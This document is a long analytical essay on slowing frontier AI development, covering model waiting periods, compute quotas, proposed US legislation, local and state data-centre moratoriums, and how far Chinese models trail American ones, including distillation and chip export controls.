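| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later |

The estimates for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027. Lifland warns that they are medians of very wide ranges.

### Why the modelled delays are short

The project's model measures an AI system by its training compute, adjusted for how efficiently the software uses that compute. Software improves through research, which depends on people, the AI systems that help them, and compute for experiments, so better AI speeds up further improvement.

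Postponing a training run barely interrupts this cycle. Researchers keep testing ideas during the delay, so the run that starts in January uses a better recipe than it would have in November. The project estimates that Anthropic's 42-day postponement sets progress back by two or three days, or about 6% of the delay.

A waiting period interrupts the cycle more directly, because researchers have to work with an older system. A simplified version shows by how much. Let C be the capability of the newest model and v(C) the speed of progress when researchers use a model of capability C. If they have to wait d days before using each new model, then

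dC/dt = v(C(t − d))

When d is short, the model in use is behind the newest one by about d × v, so progress slows by about d × v × v′, where v′ is the rate at which speed rises with capability. Adding up the extra time from the start of the period to the end gives

delay ≈ d × ln(v₁/v₀)

where v₀ and v₁ are the speeds of progress at the start and the end. If AI makes progress 2.7 times faster over the period, the total delay equals one wait, however many models the company trains. If AI makes it 7.4 times faster, the delay equals two waits. The project's estimates for a 14-day wait fit these two cases. Its estimates for longer waits come out slightly lower, as they should, because the formula overstates the effect of a long wait.

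The evaluation group METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times. The natural logarithm of 2 is about 0.7, so a 60-day wait in force throughout that speed-up would have delayed progress by about 0.7 × 60 days, or six weeks. If AI did not speed up research, the logarithm would be zero and the wait would cause no delay. Someone who doubts that AI will accelerate its own development can therefore support a waiting period without expecting it to delay new models much.

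### A pause, compute quotas and older models

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development. About a week later, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* described four stronger rules the United States could adopt by itself.

The simplest way to delay new models is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including unreleased ones. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers. Progress would then stop almost completely during the pause, although companies could stockpile training data beforehand and engineers could still find more efficient ways to run existing models.

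How much of the delay lasted would depend on how the pause ended. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a restriction on training compute leads to rapid progress later only if the government lifts it suddenly or companies evade it, in which case progress can return to where it would have been without it. A company that bought chips throughout a six-month pause could make up part of the lost time afterwards. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof argues that nobody can predict the most dangerous period well enough to time a pause, and prefers caps that officials can tighten or loosen.

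The project treats a pause as a stopgap until officials can enforce something more flexible. One such rule would require each company to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, with the code and results published. Because the research is published, auditors wouldn't have to decide what counts as safety research. A company that used this compute to make its models more capable would be funding improvements that its competitors could also use. The project still assumes that some of the research would improve capabilities, so it treats the company as having 10% of its compute for development instead of the remaining 5%.

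The formula for a lost share of a compute budget gives a rough idea of the delay. Suppose that a company now uses half its compute for development, so that the rule cuts this to a fifth of what it was. With total compute growing fourfold a year, as at Anthropic, the company would get back to its old level of research compute after

ln 5 / ln 4 ≈ 1.2 years

At the 2.6-fold growth rate of AI computing capacity overall, it would take about 1.7 years. The half is an assumption, and progress depends on more than research compute. When AI is speeding up research, the cut also weakens that effect, so the delay could be longer.

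Losing a fixed share of compute causes a one-off delay, because compute still grows at the same rate. A limit on compute growth would have a larger effect. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the length of task that an AI system can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. In this model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of task length, so AI falls further and further behind where it would have been. This assumes that AI can't set off a runaway improvement in its own software without more compute, which is contestable.

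Instead of dividing up compute, the government could allow companies to do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The public would then often get a new model before the company's own researchers could use it. By the formula for waiting periods, a nine-month wait would delay the automation of AI research by up to nine months, and the automation of white-collar work by up to eighteen. The true delays would probably be considerably shorter, because the formula overstates the effect of waits this long. Auditors would have to judge when an employee's use of a model counted as AI research.

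The most ambitious rule would cap the risk of an irreversible AI takeover. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk from a company's work over a coming period, and the government might require that risk to stay below, say, 1% a month. The rule would impose no fixed delay, because a company that made its work safer could move faster.

The ceiling is much looser than it sounds. Three companies that each ran a 1% risk every month would together pass 40% in about 17 months:

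1 − 0.99^(3 × 17) ≈ 0.40

The project chose the figure because it thinks that a takeover would be about 75% likely at full speed and that American rules alone might reduce this to about 40%. It contrasts the ceiling with the limit in aviation, where regulators allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

Competition from China limits what all four rules can achieve. The project expects domestic restrictions to gain at most about a year before Chinese companies catch up.

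### The proposals in Congress

No law yet gives the government any of these powers. Three proposals had come closest by early December 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), in the AI policy publication Transformer. Each would let a new Commerce Department regulator block dangerous models and let states keep their own stricter laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards, so its effect on the pace of development would depend mainly on how often the regulator blocked a model. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. That requirement alone would still let the company use the model in research while it waited.

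Only the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would allow the government to limit how fast capabilities grow. It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to others. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so if Congress passed it early in 2027, they would begin in the second half of 2028. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project want strict limits in place by the time companies would rather lose all their human software engineers than stop using AI. Their median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030.

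Companies have promised some of this voluntarily. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes safety commitments that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed in September. Amodei says the accord encourages companies to admit outside evaluators, as Anthropic has done. He wants legislation because a company can withdraw from a promise when a competitor pulls ahead.

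### What a month of waiting costs

A month of delay can be more expensive for an AI company than for a utility, per dollar invested. Suppose each has $10 billion tied up at 10% interest, the utility in a finished reactor and the AI company in chips. Each pays about $83 million a month in interest. A month of idleness also uses up about $20 million of the reactor's value if it would run for 40 years, and about $170 million of the chips' value if they become obsolete in five. The total is roughly $100 million for the utility and $250 million for the AI company.

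But the AI company loses that much only if its chips stand idle. Chips that were meant for a training run can serve customers instead, whereas a utility can't use an unlicensed reactor for anything else. Even the AI Futures Project's complete pause would allow companies to sell as much computing as they liked. As long as demand exceeds supply, moving chips from research to customers might raise their income for a while.

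The larger harm to a company is losing ground to competitors if it alone has to wait. If a model would lead the market for six months, a one-month delay to that model alone costs the company a sixth of the sales it would have made in the lead. In a passage that StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

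During the June removal, Anthropic could not sell its two newest models for nineteen days, but it kept selling the older ones, and its revenue grew by 47% in the following quarter. Nobody knows how much faster it would have grown otherwise. A company with one product and little cash might not have survived the interruption.

### Too weak or too easy to abuse

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Olle Häggström (2026) says he thinks the waits are far too short. He supposes that there will be six more generations of Claude before AI that nobody can stop. Even if all progress stopped during each 14-day wait, the waits would add only 6 × 14 = 84 days. He believes that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do, and he objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait alone.

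Lifland welcomes the waiting period but thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate" and doubts that a company can justify racing ahead by setting a good example. He supports regulation as well as legal liability, and agrees with Amodei that federal law should not stop states from going further.

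If the estimates in Lifland's table are right, a 14-day wait does little, as critics say. But companies and auditors would learn from it how to enforce a longer one.

Other critics worry about who would hold the power to stop a model. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a fair process set out in law. It argued that the June standard would halt nearly all new releases if officials applied it to everyone. *Fable's Return and Fallout* warns that case-by-case decisions may let only a few companies' models reach the market and may push other countries to build their own. The same article says that in February Anthropic refused to supply the Pentagon with a model that lacked safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labeled the company a supply-chain risk, which barred the department and its partners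 from using Anthropic's products. A government willing to do that could also use a safety review to punish a company.

The AI Futures Project acknowledges that a risk ceiling can be abused because it depends on assessors' judgment. Officials who disliked a company could press assessors to penalize it, and companies could press them to approve unsafe work. A compute quota is harder to abuse because it applies equally to every frontier company and an auditor can show that someone broke it. The project still considers a well-run risk ceiling the best of its four rules, because most of the time gained from a fixed quota comes while models are still relatively weak.

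Amodei proposes blocking models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match, as quoted in Ortutay (2026), *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland thinks disputed judgments are unavoidable while the science of assessing AI risk is still immature, so he would rather cap the compute that companies devote to AI research. But he would still give the government the power to block a model, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the public's interest against their own.

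## Whether opposition to data centres can limit computing power

A cap on compute would need a new federal law, but local officials can already limit compute by refusing permits for data centers. Data centers are the part of the AI industry most like a reactor because they occupy large sites, need grid connections, and depend on permits that neighbors can contest at hearings and in court. A data center proposed near Massena, New York, would draw 635 megawatts, more than half the output of a large reactor, and have 316 diesel generators, according to the Rockefeller Institute (2026).

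As with reactors, people who live near data centers bear burdens they did not choose. New power lines and substations can raise household electricity bills, and residents also complain about noise, air pollution and the water used for cooling. In May 2026 more than 350 people came to a town board meeting in Lysander, New York, to oppose a 300-megawatt data center, and the board unanimously approved a six-month moratorium.

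*Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) reviewed the past year's bills and found that worries about AI itself motivate some local activists but are almost absent from state legislation. Developers can therefore meet many of the official objections by spending money, for example on a substation or on cooling that uses less water, whereas a utility could not pay to remove the fear of a nuclear meltdown.

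A poll reported in TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* (2026) found that 59% of Americans opposed AI data centres in their own community, close to the share who opposed a local nuclear plant shortly before Three Mile Island.

### Counting the blocked projects

The most widely quoted figures on American projects blocked or delayed by local opposition come from Data Center Watch. Northeastern University's *Economist Snapshot* (2026) gives 48 projects worth $156 billion for all of 2025. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026. The total fell to 45 projects and $68 billion in the second quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Data Center Watch belongs to 10a Labs, an AI intelligence company, and sells its detailed reports, so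 it benefits from the attention that large totals attract.

Counts of projects "blocked or delayed" combine those permanently cancelled with those waiting six months for a hearing. Counts of cancellations alone are much smaller. Heatmap Pro, a data service, found 25 in 2025, up from six the year before, as Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) reports. The cancelled projects would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts, about as much as five large reactors produce. *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the climate company Relae counted 16 projects stopped by opposition in the third quarter of 2026, compared with seven a year earlier. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) puts the planned investment halted in that quarter at $64 billion.

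Even a cancellation may not reduce the country's compute. Daniel Aldrich, a professor at Northeastern, says that developers who meet organized resistance relocate instead of giving up. If a company loses a vote in one county and builds in the next, a tracker records a blocked project even though the country's new compute was only delayed. Adding up quarterly totals could also count a single project twice, as delayed in March and blocked in June.

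The cause of a cancellation is often unclear too. Fortune (2026) describes a developer that blamed changes to zoning rules when it dropped a 250-megawatt project, after residents had protested, petitioned and spoken at public meetings. A developer without customers or financing might prefer to blame local opposition.

Many of these projects were never likely to open. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that opponents mostly defeat proposals that have no equipment on order and no agreement to connect to the grid. SemiAnalysis tracks individual sites through satellite images and official filings. Its forecast of the capacity that the largest cloud companies would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 changed by about 1% over six months of headlines about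 cancellations. The firm sells these forecasts to technology companies and investors, who have a lot of money in the boom but also need accurate numbers.

The analysts were disputing an estimate by another data company, Sightline Climate, that up to half of the world's data center projects due in 2026 could be late because of power constraints and equipment shortages as well as opposition. Axios reported the estimate in *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that Sightline took unrealistic announcements at face value and missed much of the construction under way.

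Opposition to data centres has so far had a small effect, measured by how much new capacity opens late. This is a better measure than the value of blocked and delayed projects, which came to $198 billion in the first half of 2026. That is a large sum next to Goldman Sachs's forecast that four companies will spend $5.3 trillion by 2030, or about $440 billion every six months. But the forecast covers investment that four rich companies intend to make, whereas an announced project may take many years to spend its budget and may never have had the money.

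### Moratoriums and what they cover

Counts of local moratoriums on data centres differ about tenfold. The Bipartisan Policy Center found 54 in July 2026, according to S&P Global (2026). By October SemiAnalysis counted more than 300, and Heatmap, which includes limits as well as bans, counts more than 530 localities. Most moratoriums are pauses while officials write standards (Aton 2026, *Coming to a county near you*), though the resulting patchwork of rules adds time and expense.

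Many places that adopted moratoriums on data centres had no projects to stop. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes a six-month moratorium in Harpersville, Alabama, and one lasting through 2031 in Independence County, Arkansas, neither of which had received a proposal. SemiAnalysis checked about 21 GW of projects in areas with moratoriums, excluding a statewide pause in Texas, and expected delays to only three, totalling about 2.3 GW. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* compares that 2.3 GW with the 38 GW due to open in 2027. Most of the other projects were already protected from the new rules or would not need the suspended approval until after the pause ended.

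States can restrict data centres much more than towns can. In April 2026 Maine's legislature passed an 18-month pause on data centres above 20 megawatts, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because lawmakers would not exempt a redevelopment project in the town of Jay. The pause would have had little effect on national capacity, since Maine had less than 5 megawatts planned.

More was at stake in New York. Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026) notes that more than 12 GW of large projects of all kinds were seeking grid connections in the state. On July 14 Governor Kathy Hochul ordered the first statewide moratorium, which halts new data centers above 50 megawatts while officials study their effects. The legislature had passed a tougher one-year pause in June, starting at 20 megawatts. Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center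 Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (2026) reported on December 2 that a bill with strict rules for data centers was on its way to Hochul.

In October, Oregon stopped issuing air and water-discharge permits to data center projects until July 2027. It had already barred them from state land. DCD's *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits* (2026) calls the permit pause a de facto moratorium.

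### The pause in Texas

Texas is the largest American market for data centers. On August 3 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center waiting to connect to the main state grid, and the grid operator postponed its first round of approvals. The energy research firm BloombergNEF estimated that this put 49.8 GW of projects, about 20% of the national pipeline, at risk of delay (Utility Dive, 2026). More than 70% of that capacity was at an early stage. *Texas Just Discovered It Has a Veto Over the AI Build* (Universal Asset Owners, 2026) reports that the Energy Information Administration cited the pause when it lowered a forecast in its August outlook.

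On September 21 Abbott went further and told the state's environmental regulator to suspend data center permits. The suspension also affected developers who planned to generate their own power instead of using the grid. The regulator resumed reviewing permits about eight weeks later, in mid-November. By then Abbott had lost his bid for re-election (Foxhall 2026, *Texas officials resume environmental permits for data centers*).

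The next pause in Texas could be longer. Focal News' *Texas Resumes Data Center Permits After Abbott's Pause* (2026) reports that the governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, has promised to impose a new moratorium when she takes office in January. During the campaign, she said it would last until legislators gave communities a voice, protected household electricity bills and ended tax incentives for data centers. The legislature's regular session ends on May 31, and any new rules might not take effect until late summer.

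A short freeze does little harm to buildings already under construction. Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026), in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, estimate that builders have started about three-quarters of the capacity due in 2027 in the 20 leading states. They are more worried about 2028, when they expect the country to add 62.2 GW, most of which builders have not started. Texas accounts for close to 30% of it.

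Forecasts of how much Texas will build differ widely. Thirty percent of 62.2 GW is almost 19 GW in a single year, whereas BloombergNEF expects the main Texas grid to gain only about 8 GW of data centres by 2030. Sites with their own power may explain some of the difference, but if BloombergNEF's forecast is more accurate, a Texas moratorium would reduce the country's compute by much less.

### What lost capacity would do to AI

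These forecasters measure the effect of opposition in gigawatts or dollars. BloombergNEF, for example, estimated that the first Texas pause put up to $8 billion of revenue at risk by early 2027. A rough calculation can convert gigawatts into an estimate of how long AI would be delayed.

Suppose that total AI compute grows by a factor G each year. If companies keep their old chips running, chips installed during the year supply a share 1 − 1/G of the compute at the end of it. If a fraction f of the year's new data centers never opens, and nobody finds another home for their chips, the share of total compute lost is

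s = f × (1 − 1/G)

The delay is then ln(1/(1 − s)) / ln G years, as it was for a lost share of a budget. Losing a whole year's data centers (f = 1) gives a delay of exactly one year, as it should. With the 2.6-fold growth that Epoch AI measured, SemiAnalysis's figures give these results:

| Capacity lost | Share of that year's additions | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 GW that local moratoriums are likely to delay, if all due in 2027 | 6% | 2 weeks |
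| All of Texas's additions in 2028 | 30% | 2.6 months |
| 30 GW due in 2028 | 48% | 4.4 months |

The 30 GW is all the capacity planned for 2028 in states where a candidate for governor wanted a pause. Barkin and colleagues calculated it before the November elections as the amount at risk if all those candidates won, and they did not expect all of it to be delayed.

The calculation assumes that AI companies lose the same share of compute as the country does, and that the lost capacity is never replaced. In practice, most of that capacity would open late or somewhere else, so the delays should be shorter than calculated. A developer short of chips could also protect its research by serving fewer customers.

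Repeated refusals would be more serious than a one-off delay because they would lower the rate of progress, which would be much closer to what happened to reactors. If states refused 48% of new capacity every year, compute would grow about 1.8-fold a year instead of 2.6-fold, and growth that would have taken three years would take almost five.

### Legal tools old and new

The National Environmental Policy Act gave opponents of reactors a powerful tool. From 1970 it required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major decisions. The Atomic Energy Commission at first told its licensing boards that they need not consider those effects unless someone raised them at a hearing. Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland sued, and in July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the commission itself had to weigh a plant's environmental harm against its benefits at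 every important stage of licensing.

The licensing halt that followed was national because every reactor needed permission from the same agency. Most data centers need no federal license, so a court that overturns a county's approval stops only that project. The act still applies when a developer needs a federal decision, such as one on an interstate pipeline. But in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court told judges to defer to agencies on how much a review must cover, which makes another ruling like Calvert Cliffs less likely.

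Opponents and regulators can still hold up a well-funded project for years. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe a campus planned for Oracle in Doña Ana County, New Mexico. The developers wanted to power it with two gas-fired systems, each emitting just under the 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year at which stricter pollution rules apply. State regulators found that each could exceed that threshold. They received about 7,155 public comments, ordered a hearing and put off their decision by three months.

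In April 2026 Oracle replaced the turbines with fuel cells, which pollute much less but still need gas from a new pipeline. The state had refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and in May the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission began a full review that required a study of other routes. SemiAnalysis now expects the first power in 2029, though Oracle had told investors it would deliver the site in the first half of 2027.

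Once construction is under way, a data center's owner usually faces less risk than a reactor's owner did, because most moratoriums apply to new projects. An 18-month pause in Montgomery County, Maryland, for example, affects only projects without building permits. But the bill New York's legislature passed in June would also stop data centers from starting operations. An owner could then be left with a finished building it could not use, as Shoreham's owners were with their reactor, while the chips inside lost value every month.

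The condition for ending a moratorium may matter more than its planned length. In 1976 California stopped approving reactors until the federal government had an approved way to dispose of used fuel. Nearly fifty years later it still had none, and the ban remained in force. States had no power to regulate radiation safety, but the Supreme Court upheld the ban in 1983 because California had justified it on economic grounds. Most local data center moratoriums end on a fixed date. Hinojosa's would end only when the legislature acted, so opponents of data centers could prolong it by blocking a bill.

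### Could local refusals become a national limit?

The first requirement is that restrictions spread to the states where companies build most. Barkin and colleagues looked at 13 states with 70% of the capacity expected in 2028. Of the 20 major-party nominees for governor in ten of those states, nine wanted a pause and 11 wanted conditions, with the two parties split about evenly. In Virginia, the Loudoun County board voted in September to pause new applications, according to DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit* (2026). A Virginia state senator has also proposed a three-year statewide moratorium.

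Conditions are much less of a threat than pauses, because a developer can pay for grid upgrades, study its water use or stop asking officials to sign secrecy agreements, and then build. Barkin and colleagues estimate that if the less restrictive candidate had won everywhere, only 5.7 GW would have been exposed to a pause. By the same formula, that is a delay of about three weeks.

A shortage of power could limit compute even where nobody objects to data centres. Requests to connect to the main Texas grid came to about 474 GW in August, more than five times the highest demand the grid has ever met, and about 90% were for data centres. Many of these projects will never be built, but the grid operator still has to work out which ones are real. In Tonawanda, New York, a $2 billion project was on hold in June because of a backlog at the state's grid operator. Scarce power also strengthens the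 opposition, because residents expect to pay for new power stations through their bills.

Developers can avoid the queue for a grid connection by generating their own electricity. *The Great Power Secession* (Hester, 2026) describes a Texas ranch where a company says the state has authorized 7.65 GW of gas-fired generation for data centers. But large gas turbines can take years to arrive, and on-site plants need air permits. The Texas freeze in September and the dispute in New Mexico show that a developer who leaves the grid gives environmental regulators more control over the project.

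The easiest way around a local ban is to build elsewhere. A utility had to serve customers in its own territory, but a company can train a model almost anywhere with enough power. Robert Montejo, a lawyer for data centre developers, told S&P Global that broad moratoriums can push projects into states with more predictable rules. Moving would be harder if several large states acted together. Other countries could take some of the projects, but SemiAnalysis expects the United States to add 38 GW of the about 50 GW of new capacity worldwide in 2027. Data Center Watch has also found campaigns against data centres in Europe, Australia and South Africa.

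A federal moratorium would stop developers from avoiding restrictions by moving to another state. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandra Ocasio-Cortez have introduced a bill that would halt data center construction until Congress passed comprehensive AI safety laws and broad labor protections. The bill is the main proposal that links data centers to the dangers of AI, and its conditions would be hard to meet. It has little chance under the current government. Bernard found that congressional Republicans, who are closer to the White House, are less willing than state Republicans to restrict data centers.

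*Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects* (Uko, 2026) reports that President Trump has said communities refusing data centers "want to end up being backwards and poor". His administration has so far relied on a voluntary pledge by companies to protect households from higher electricity bills. Congress could go further and override local refusals, as it did in 1996, when it barred towns from rejecting cell towers over radio emissions that meet federal limits. An override for data centers would have to cover zoning, water and electricity prices, which states and towns have long controlled. Its supporters in Congress would also have to defend it to voters, most of whom don't want a data center nearby.

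## Whether rival companies and countries would carry on regardless

Even a US halt to data center construction would bind only companies that build there. When American utilities stopped ordering reactors in the 1970s, France, Japan and South Korea, which have little oil or gas of their own, kept building them. China, which needed more power from every source, later built dozens.

### Building and inventing

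These countries built many plants but invented much less. Nearly all their plants are water-cooled types that engineers had developed by the 1960s, and even the unusual designs are old. China's HTR-PM, which began producing power in 2021, holds its fuel in a bed of pebbles, as a German demonstration reactor did from 1967 to 1988. In *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, Heninger attributes this to American rules breaking up the clusters where invention happens. He sees the same pattern in vaccines. Russia and China relaxed their rules during the pandemic and approved vaccines before Western countries did, but those vaccines worked less well.

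France, West Germany and the Soviet Union had nuclear laboratories that American rules could not close, but they didn't replace the water-cooled reactor either, which suggests that the design was good enough. Some American invention continued under those rules. Westinghouse designed the AP1000, with its new emergency cooling system, but the first one entered service in China in 2018.

In AI, building means copying abilities that some model already has, and inventing means reaching abilities that no model has yet. An American slowdown could have little effect on the copying and still delay superintelligence, provided nobody else took over the inventing. Heninger's point about clusters is less reassuring for AI than it was for reactors, because China already has several companies working close to the frontier.

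### How far behind the followers are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open-weight and proprietary models in days. For each major open-weight model, Raschka counts the days from when a publicly available proprietary model first scored as well on a common index to when the developer published the open model's weights.

| Open-weight model | Country | Weights published | Days behind |
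|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | United States | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | China | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | November 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | United States | December 2026 | 175 |

When the Chinese company Moonshot published its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, the model matched Claude Fable 5.1, which was 64 days old. That lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model, so by December 3 it was 93 days. On that date Kimi scored 337 on the index and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model trailed the best Chinese one by about three months, so a ban on American open-weight models would not remove the most capable open-weight models from the internet.

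Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026, while its earlier estimate was three months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, estimates the lag at 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found that another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was about eight months behind.

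The measures even disagree about whether the gap is closing. The 17-test analysis found the smallest gap around the release of DeepSeek-R1. Raschka, however, puts that model 130 days behind, further than either Kimi model in his list. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the new Kimi scored 55 on a different index in October, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of three leading American models at 53. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state-owned China Daily, reports a gap of around 3%, the lowest on record. But a gap in scores can change in a day. After the release of Fable 5.2, Kimi was 8% behind on Raschka's index.

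In December 2026, Chinese models trail American ones by roughly three to four months on widely used public measures and perhaps eight months on harder private tests. These figures compare only released models. American companies have stronger models in-house, so the gap that matters for invention is probably longer, although Chinese companies may also be holding models back.

### Learning from a rival's model

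Followers can stay close partly because they learn from the leaders' models. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. The leader has already paid for the experiments that made those answers good, so the follower pays only for the answers and its own training. The follower still needs enough chips to train a large model, and imitation alone rarely produces a model much better than the one it imitates.

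Anthropic said in September that it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude that looked like distillation, according to *路透：算力禁令加防蒸餾 中國AI模型延期* (陳, 2026), a Taiwanese article based largely on Reuters reporting. Anthropic named Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) among the companies responsible. Moonshot had denied in July that Kimi K3 owed its performance to distillation and credited its own improvements to the model's architecture.

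Anthropic and OpenAI have since made distillation harder, and the results give some idea of how much followers depended on it. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship. One person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on increasingly effective safeguards, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai instead released a smaller model, built on one with 750 billion parameters, and says a new design lets it match models three or four times as large. If that is true, Chinese companies can improve their models through new designs as well as distillation.

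American competitors also weaken each other's defenses. Reuters reports that Moonshot turned to Google's and Meta's models when OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). So a company that limits access to its best model protects its methods only if its rivals do the same.

### Whether a slowdown gives away the lead

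Critics such as Leavy, who called Amodei's plan a gift to China, assume that Chinese companies would maintain their present speed while American ones slowed. The AI Futures Project argues that Chinese companies would slow down too, because they would have weaker American models to distill and fewer American methods to copy or steal. In July it put the American lead at 4 to 8 months, but estimated that Chinese companies would need about a year to catch up if American ones stopped completely.

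Those two figures imply how fast Chinese companies would advance with nothing new to copy. Let L be the American lead, in months of progress at full American speed, and k the fraction of that speed at which Chinese companies would advance. They would catch up after L/k months, so a six-month lead that takes twelve months to close gives k = 1/2, or half of full American speed.

Now suppose that American companies slow to a fraction s of full speed instead of stopping. The gap has been fairly steady, so Chinese companies move at about full speed when American ones do. If their speed falls evenly from there to k as the Americans slow down, then

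Chinese speed = k + (1 − k)s

The gap closes at the difference between the two speeds, which is k(1 − s), so

time to catch up = L / (k(1 − s))

With the project's numbers, the lead lasts one year if American companies stop, two years if they slow to half speed, and four years if they slow to three-quarters speed. In every case the American frontier ends up L/k, or 12 months, behind where it would have been, so a longer, milder slowdown doesn't add to the delay.

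If Chinese companies learned nothing from American ones, k would be 1 and the United States could delay for only six months without losing its lead. On these assumptions, learning from the leader doubles that to twelve months. But the project estimated the lead before the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro. If the lead is now three months, the possible delay falls from twelve months to six.

The project also thinks racing might not preserve the American lead. American companies can't yet keep a determined government from stealing their models, so China could steal superhuman AI soon after the United States built it. Slowing down while improving security might leave a larger lead when it matters most. If China started to pull ahead, the project expects the United States could speed up again.

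Nuclear history gives reason to doubt that last step. Regulators took 46 years after Three Mile Island to start rewriting their rules broadly, and a lead of a few months is too short for even a brief argument in Congress. A domestic slowdown is safer if the law sets an end date or lets officials lift the limit quickly, though companies would lobby to lift it too soon.

Followers may fall behind for reasons unrelated to American rules. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) attributes the long-run gap between open and closed models more to economics than to ability. A company that earns a lot from its models can pay for the next one, whereas a developer that publishes its weights gives up much of that income.

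### Export controls as a test

The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. This is the closest thing to an experiment on whether limited compute slows a capable rival. After four years, the best Chinese models were only months behind, so at first sight the controls seemed to have failed.

But Chinese companies could still use the chips by renting them in other countries. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites a report by The Information, a technology news site, that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in the development of Kimi K3. The record up to 2026 is therefore better evidence of what happens under a control with a large gap than of what happens when a rival runs short of chips.

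The Commerce Department moved to close the gap with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. Companies now need a license to give Chinese firms more computing power in overseas data centers than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. Operators that were already doing so have 90 days to apply. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second in typical training, so a cluster of 750, running constantly at top speed, would do about

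750 × 10^15 × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 2.4 × 10^25 operations a year

Even at top speed, it would need more than four years to reach 10^26 operations, the scale at which California's law applies to a developer. Real clusters run well below top speed and would take longer.

Companies reacted within days. The Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. Moonshot cancelled a $150 million deal for newer Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data center, according to The Information. Moonshot has released a major model about every six months, but people familiar with the company told Reuters that the gap could stretch to 12 months or more if it lost all its overseas computing. In that case, its next major model, Kimi K4, might not arrive until mid-2027.

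If only Kimi K4 is late, Moonshot will be delayed once, by about six months. If every later release also took twice as long and brought the same improvement, the company would be moving at half its old speed. Kimi K3.1 Pro matches an American model from September 1, so if no other company published a better open-weight model before July, the lag on Raschka's measure would reach ten months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible gap at up to nine months.

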